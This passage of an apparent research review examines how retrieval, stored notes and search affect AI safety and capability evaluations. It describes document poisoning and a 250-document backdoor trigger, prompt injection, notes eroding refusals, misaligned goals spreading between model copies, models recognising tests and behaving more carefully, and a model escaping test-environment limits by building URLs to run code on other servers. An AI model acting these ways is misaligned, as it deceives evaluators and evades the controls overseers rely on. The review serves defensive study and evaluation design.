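| No search | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 |
| One fixed search per question | 51.0 | 87.3 | 48.8 |
| Search agent | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 |
| Agent trained for accuracy | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 |
| Agent trained for accuracy and safety | 0.2 | 1.9 | 54.9 |

The agent did less harm than the fixed search because it could choose not to search. Training it only to find correct answers made it search more often and give more harmful answers. The last version trained on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. Leaving aside scaling and a penalty for bad formatting, its reward for a harmful request was

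$$r = s + 0.01 \sum_t 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v_t$$

where $s$ is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe and otherwise a score from 1 to 4 for how helpful it is. For each search $t$, $v_t$ is 1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it isn't. The second term looks tiny, but without it the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 5.8% instead of 0.2%.

This is a good reply to the Bloomberg study because it suggests that the loss of safety comes from a gap in training and isn't an unavoidable result of retrieval. An and colleagues themselves recommended safety training designed for retrieval. But the results have limits. Part of the improvement came from searching less, since the safety-trained agent searched on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% for the agent trained for accuracy alone. The safety training also used requests from the same source as the WildTeaming test. A 3-billion-parameter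 version still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests, so this training may not be enough for a very small reasoning core. And all the agents searched an old copy of Wikipedia, which contains much less dangerous material than the live web.

Filtering reduced harmful answers far less than training did. For the agent trained for accuracy, blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them to 35.2%.

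### Hostile and false documents

In those studies, nobody was trying to mislead the models through the documents. The risk is greater if an attacker can add text to a store or publish pages that a search will find. The attacker might plant a false claim or use prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction from its user.

False documents can strongly influence the answers of a model that reads them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) planted a few passages for each targeted question in a store of millions, and the model then gave the attackers' chosen false answer to about 90% of those questions. That figure covers only the targeted questions, not the store's answers in general. In the KARLA team's experiment with swapped facts, KARLA's training also made the model more likely to give the new, false answers. The team rightly counted this as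 a success, because a system that people can correct has to follow its store, but an attacker benefits from the same property.

Defences have had mixed results. Nawal and colleagues tried Llama Guard at several points in the process:

- When it checked only the pages, it flagged 39% of those that directly helped with a harmful request.
- When it checked only the answers, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without. But it also wrongly flagged 21 to 25% of safe answers.
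- When it checked the request and the page together, it caught 86% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. It caught only 35% when the request itself looked innocent.

These filters look for dangerous content, so they would probably miss a false statement about something ordinary, such as who runs a company. Provenance is more useful against false statements because it lets a system give more weight to sources that outsiders can't edit.

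An attacker can also tamper with training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, a phrase that made it produce gibberish. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more ordinary text. It is less certain that so few documents could implant more harmful behaviour.

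A document store is easier to attack than a model's weights, but also easier to repair. A planted document takes effect as soon as the search system indexes it, but it affects only answers to questions for which the retriever returns it. It appears in the search log, and deleting it ends the attack unless the system has already copied the claim into its notes. Tampered training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. Every copy of that model then carries the change, which is hard to find or remove.

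### Notes that carry over from one task to the next

An agent's own notes can also weaken its safety training, even when they contain nothing false or hostile. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmless tasks, write a short lesson after each one and read the three most relevant lessons before each new task. When the researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, all seven models became more likely to carry them out. The table shows results for some of these models on harmful tasks in a web browser. The last column shows results when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

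| Harmful tasks carried out (%) | Without notes | With notes | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes must therefore have caused the change. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes recorded how to complete tasks but never when to decline them, which encouraged the agents to act. Some of the change came from the agents' improved ability rather than their willingness to act. In a second test on household tasks, 18 to 39% of the newly unsafe cases occurred mainly because the notes had helped the agent write its commands in the right format. Adding notes about past refusals made the agents safer, but they did worse on harmless tasks because they refused too often.

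The change can be sudden. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety was stable for many rounds and then collapsed at round 60. The paper suggests that a specific incident in an agent's experience can set off such a collapse. A developer who checked the agent only in its first few weeks would miss a later collapse.

Notes about users can also affect tasks to which they aren't relevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored user preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, then set them professional tasks to which the preferences didn't apply. The preferences degraded the settings the models chose in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral notes. An agent might pick the cheapest backup plan for a hospital because its user likes cheap flights.

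Stored notes can also make a model less honest. Models tend to agree with their users, and Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, point out that an agent may write a user's mistaken claim into its notes and treat it as trusted information in a later conversation. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes can also turn a mild preference into a strong one. A note that someone "usually prefers trains" might become "prefers trains" and eventually "won't fly".

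### Could memory change what a model values?

Before most of this evidence existed, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued more broadly in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that some of what an agent learns will change how it applies its values, even if its weights don't change. Herd compares a model without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but can't learn a job. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to let agents record what they learn.

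Herd gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals. An AI might similarly conclude that the word "people" covers some AI systems, and store that conclusion. Its training to be helpful and harmless to people would then lead to quite different behaviour. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent such conclusions without also preventing the useful learning that memory is for.

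Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains how a rare problem might become common. If one copy of a model, in one unusual situation, adopts a goal that depends on long-term influence, it has a reason to write notes that will persuade later copies to share that goal. Most other passing ideas give it no such reason, so goals of this kind could spread through a shared memory more readily than harmless ones. Tests before release might miss this because they can't reproduce months of accumulated notes.

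In a 2025 comment on Herd's essay, the writer Gwern objected that ChatGPT's memory seemed to be ordinary retrieval with a written summary of the user, and that it hadn't made much difference. OpenAI has since improved the system. Redwood Research conceded that the threat was speculative and that nobody had seen a clear example. A developer can also clear an agent's notes and return to the original model, which is much easier than undoing a change to the weights. Herd accepts that training the underlying model well is still important and doesn't think disaster is inevitable.

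A 2026 experiment comes closer to what Herd described. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, 2026) reports on 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a document. In half of them, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explanation. Those agents then rated the system they worked in as slightly less legitimate, by 2 to 5% on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future copy of themselves. Copies that read notes from the repetitive job expressed similar doubts, although their own work was easy.

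The shifts were small, and some of the agents' writing showed that they suspected an experiment. One reader argued that the models were playing the part of a frustrated worker, a pattern from their training data, and that their preferences hadn't changed. Imas largely accepts this but replies that the part still matters if the agent playing it is approving insurance claims or choosing job applicants. The experiment measured only the agents' survey answers and short pieces of writing, so it doesn't show that they would have decided claims differently.

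*Inherited Goal Drift* tested models' actions in simulated stock trading. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under deliberate pressure. But when they continued from the records of a weaker agent that had strayed from the goal, they often strayed too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal.

These results support the first half of Herd's argument, that stored text can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. They offer little support for the idea that agents will develop lasting new values, because in each case the change may last only while the agent keeps reading the notes. The precautions Redwood Research suggests are worthwhile whether or not the changes last. A developer can keep notes in plain text, split them into separate stores, clear them from time to time and repeat safety tests during use. It can also have a second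 copy of the model, without access to the notes, check the agent's actions, although that copy may lack the context to spot a bad one.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the context window

Developers can also keep safety rules outside the weights. A traditional safety classifier, which labels content as allowed or not, learns its rules from examples, so the developer has to retrain it to change a rule, as McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take the developer's written policy as input along with the content they classify. A health forum could change its rule on medical advice and enforce the new version the same day, without retraining the model.

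OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which a model got credit only if it gave the correct label under several policies at once. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models at the time. OpenAI ran this test itself. According to TechInformed, the company acknowledges that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that reading a policy for every item takes time and computing.

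Only the policy is outside the weights in this design. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company trained the models to reason from whatever policy they receive, so the ability to interpret and obey a policy still comes from training. People can read and correct the policy, but they can't tell from reading it whether the model will follow it.

Written policies and trained refusals have complementary strengths and weaknesses. Someone who downloads an open model can delete a written policy in seconds, but removing a trained refusal requires changing the weights, through further training or direct editing. A written policy also shares the context window with retrieved pages and old notes, which may lead the model to depart from the policy. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's policy outweighs a sentence on a web page.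 But *Inherited Goal Drift* found that models that were good at ranking instructions weren't reliably better at resisting drift.

If developers rely on rules trained into the weights, their safety training needs to include the documents, searches and long collections of notes that agents now work with. *SafeSearch* shows that this can work for searches, at least in a small model, but similar training for notes would have to avoid the excessive refusals that Zhao and colleagues found. Developers who rely on written rules instead need to train more general skills, such as applying an unfamiliar policy correctly and ignoring instructions from sources with no authority. It seems sensible to train the few rules that should never change into the weights and leave the rest in text.

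A small reasoning core might have more trouble following both kinds of rule. To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to recognise the danger, which takes some knowledge of the subject. A model trained on data with virology filtered out might not recognise a dangerous question about a virus, or a dangerous paper it has just retrieved. A written policy could list the warning signs, but someone would have to think of them in advance, and a detailed list would put back some of the knowledge that the filter removed.

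## What safety evaluations measure when a model can search

Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, including whether it could help someone make a weapon. Testing the model alone measures what it can recall from its weights and what it can work out from that. Testing the same model with a search tool measures a larger system, which includes the store, the retriever and the model's skill in using them. That system is closer to what users will have.

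Let $S(M)$ be a model's score alone and $S(M, D_t)$ its score with a store $D$ as it stands on date $t$. The benefit of search is then

$$G_t = S(M, D_t) - S(M)$$

$S(M)$ stays about the same until someone changes the weights, but $G_t$ can change whenever the store changes. Suppose a model can't recall who first played at the Boardwalk and can't find a page with the answer. If a fan posts a list of the club's concerts the next day, the model can answer the question without any change to its weights. A model could likewise find a dangerous laboratory method that someone publishes after the safety tests. A policy that requires these tests only when a new model comes out would miss this change.

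### Scores with and without search

Developers often publish both scores for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions. The Claude figures below come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the models. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE* lists the Chinese models' scores as of February 2026, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Grok 4's.

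| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

The strongest models gained least from tools. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because tools removed about 30% of Kimi K2.5's errors but only about 10% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Perhaps the Claude models could already recall or work out most of what a search would find. Anthropic may also have done more than other developers to stop its models from finding the test's answers online. The models could run code as well as search, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of search.

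Humanity's Last Exam aims to include only questions that a quick internet search can't answer, so a small gain from retrieval on it is a poor guide to other subjects. Retrieval made a far larger difference on SimpleQA's obscure facts, for example.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite scores recall and search separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested recall with 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, keeping only questions that were hard for several open models. The search test uses different questions and gives the model a search tool. The table shows six of the 15 models.

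| Model | Recall (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |

The two columns use different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the benefit of search. Comparing models within each column is more useful. GPT-5 mini was 40 points behind GPT-5 on recall but 10 behind on search. Across all 15 models, recall scores spanned 61 points and search scores spanned 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on recall and thirteenth on search. A low recall score can also reflect caution, since a model that declines to answer doesn't get the question right.

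These models are about a year old, but the pattern matters for safety testing. Someone who judged GPT-5 mini by its recall would badly underestimate what it could do with a search engine. The gap would probably be even larger for a small reasoning core.

### When the test's answers are online

Search can also make a model look better than it is, if the agent finds the test while searching. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination. In one of their examples, an agent working through a medical question opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer, so it stopped reasoning and copied that answer.

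They distinguish three kinds of contamination:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search returns the address of a likely source of test questions, such as a dataset's page on Hugging Face.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent finds the question's wording, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent finds the question together with its answer.

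The middle category doesn't suit every test. Finding the article behind a question may be a shortcut when the question tests medical reasoning, but it is the whole task when the question asks who first played at the Boardwalk.

To detect the first kind, Wang and colleagues matched web addresses against a list of patterns. For the second, they measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question and divided it by the question's length. For the third, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether the page gave the answer. On one test where people also checked the pages, this judge found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. Han and others (2025) had looked only for Hugging Face addresses, a method that misses forums, exam sites and question banks.

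The table shows results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. The percentages in the first two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Test | Any sign of contamination (%) | Found question with answer (%) | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.8 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
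| MedMCQA | 74.5 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 48.3 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 31.9 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |

The first column probably overstates the problem, because it counts any search that returned a page from a site such as GitHub, even if the agent never opened the page. Leaked answers are more serious, and they were common only on MedMCQA, an older test that many exam sites have copied. When the agent found a MedMCQA question with its answer, it was right about 97.5% of the time. Without search, it got 72.5% of the whole test right. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without search, the leaked answers account for about 6 of the 15 points that search added.

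Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. The largest estimate is for Humanity's Last Exam, and it matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%). With so few questions, a gap that size could easily be chance. The comparison also assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the questions with signs of contamination, perhaps because hard questions made it search for longer and so find more suspicious pages. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 4%.

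The rate of contamination also depends on the agent. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi DeepResearch found answers to fewer than 3% of that test's questions. Some tasks seem less exposed. *Agent2World* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web while writing programs that simulate an environment. The paper compares everything the agent retrieved with the correct programs, looking for identical runs of ten tokens, and concludes that the agent wasn't copying solutions directly. This check would miss a solution that a web page had reworded.

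When Anthropic tests Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks sites known to discuss the test, has Claude Opus 5 review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the model got it from a page about the test. The blocklist includes web archives, a translation service and code search pages, which could show copies of blocked pages. Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in its search results or on pages it has read. Anthropic added this rule after finding that a model could get around the limits of the test environment by building its own web addresses and using them to run code on other companies' servers.

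Models have sometimes recognised during a search that they were taking a test. A model that does may look for the answer key and so seem more capable than it is. In a test of its behaviour, it may act more carefully than it would with a real user. Overestimating a model's safety is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer might release a model that it should have held back.

For the same reason, precautions that suit an ordinary exam can make a test of dangerous capabilities less accurate. Evaluators can reasonably block the answer key, but if they also block real scientific sources, the test will miss help that an attacker could get.

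### What counts as added risk

Many tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much a model helps a person, so the result depends on what the person could have done without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest example, an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They got goals but no instructions. The two groups differed in what they could look up:

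- The internet group (76 people) could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other ordinary websites. They could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models on their laptops and on the network.
- The AI group (77 people) could use all of those websites and also the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

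Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. Now suppose the comparison group had only had a textbook, and one of its 76 members had succeeded. The ratio would have been almost 4, and the same AI group would have seemed to show that language models are dangerous, although the websites might have provided all the help.

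Because so few people finished, the result is also compatible with a model making success two and a half times as likely. The AI group did better on some partial measures. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

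The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Much of what they lacked was practical skill, which is easier to learn from a video than from text, whether that text comes from a web page or a model's weights.

The right comparison group depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. To measure the total effect of AI, the comparison group should have the web but no language models, as in this trial. A developer deciding whether to release a new model might reasonably give the comparison group the web and the models people can already use. That baseline rises with every release, so each model could seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing. Evaluators should therefore report each group's success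 rate as well as the difference between the groups.

The comparison with the web matters most for a model that stores little relevant knowledge in its weights but uses retrieved text well, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. An evaluator can measure the added risk from such a model only by giving both the model and the comparison group access to the same pages.

### How system cards handle search

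Published trials have for some time compared people who have a model and the web with people who have only the web. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. As of July 2025, the institute had found no such trial from the other six companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

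For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to develop dangerous scenarios, generally using a version of the model without safeguards but with web search and research tools. They rated its help from 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks or a "simple web search", to 4, meaning help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0.

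Giving testers a model that can search is realistic, and it makes the result relevant to systems whose knowledge is mostly external. The scale also includes a web baseline. But a simple search is a weak baseline, since a determined person might spend weeks searching. Each expert also had to imagine what that person would find, and the disagreement between the chemistry experts suggests that these estimates differ widely.

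Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 also relied on estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems for 16 hours with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

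Those estimates suggest that the model saves a lot of time, but they can't replace a comparison group because no team attempted the same task with only a search engine. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants Anthropic to specify what score would have crossed it. Anthropic would also need to specify what the people in the comparison could look up.

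### What an evaluator has to decide

A test result for a model with search is hard to interpret unless the evaluator records how the search worked.

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Store | The live web, a saved copy or a private collection; any blocked sites; how the system divides and indexes the documents |
| Date | When the test ran, and when someone made the copy |
| Permissions | Which documents and tools the model could use, and which users will have the same access |
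| Search | Whether the model or a fixed program controls it, and how many searches it can make |
| Repeat tests | Which changes to the store will trigger a new test |

The indexing details matter because they are fixed before the system receives any question. Tang and colleagues explain that cutting a document into pieces of fixed length can split an idea in two, so the retriever may find only half of it. Two systems with the same model and documents could therefore get different scores.

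A saved copy of the web lets an evaluator compare two models fairly or repeat a test a year later. Test answers are also easier to remove from a saved copy. But the copy goes out of date, so an evaluator can't use it to see what a model might do with a page that appeared last week. The live web is more realistic, but nobody can repeat the test exactly. Where money allows, an evaluator should test the model alone, with a saved copy, and with the live web. Wang and colleagues also recommend recording every query and page so that others can check whether a high score came from skill or from a leaked answer.

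Different permissions create more versions of a system to test, since vetted users may have access to documents that the public doesn't. It would make sense to test the version with the most access first, because if it can't help with a dangerous task, the others probably can't either. This shortcut is less reliable for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, since even harmless documents can make a model less likely to refuse.

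Evaluators could not repeat every test after every change, because the web changes constantly. They could instead rerun a small fixed set of questions each month and repeat the full tests if the scores rise noticeably. Some changes should trigger a full test immediately, such as connecting a new scientific database, giving more users access to restricted files or letting the model keep notes between tasks.

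A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control these choices after release. It should therefore test the model beforehand with a good search tool and a wide range of documents, even if the published version has no search tool of its own.
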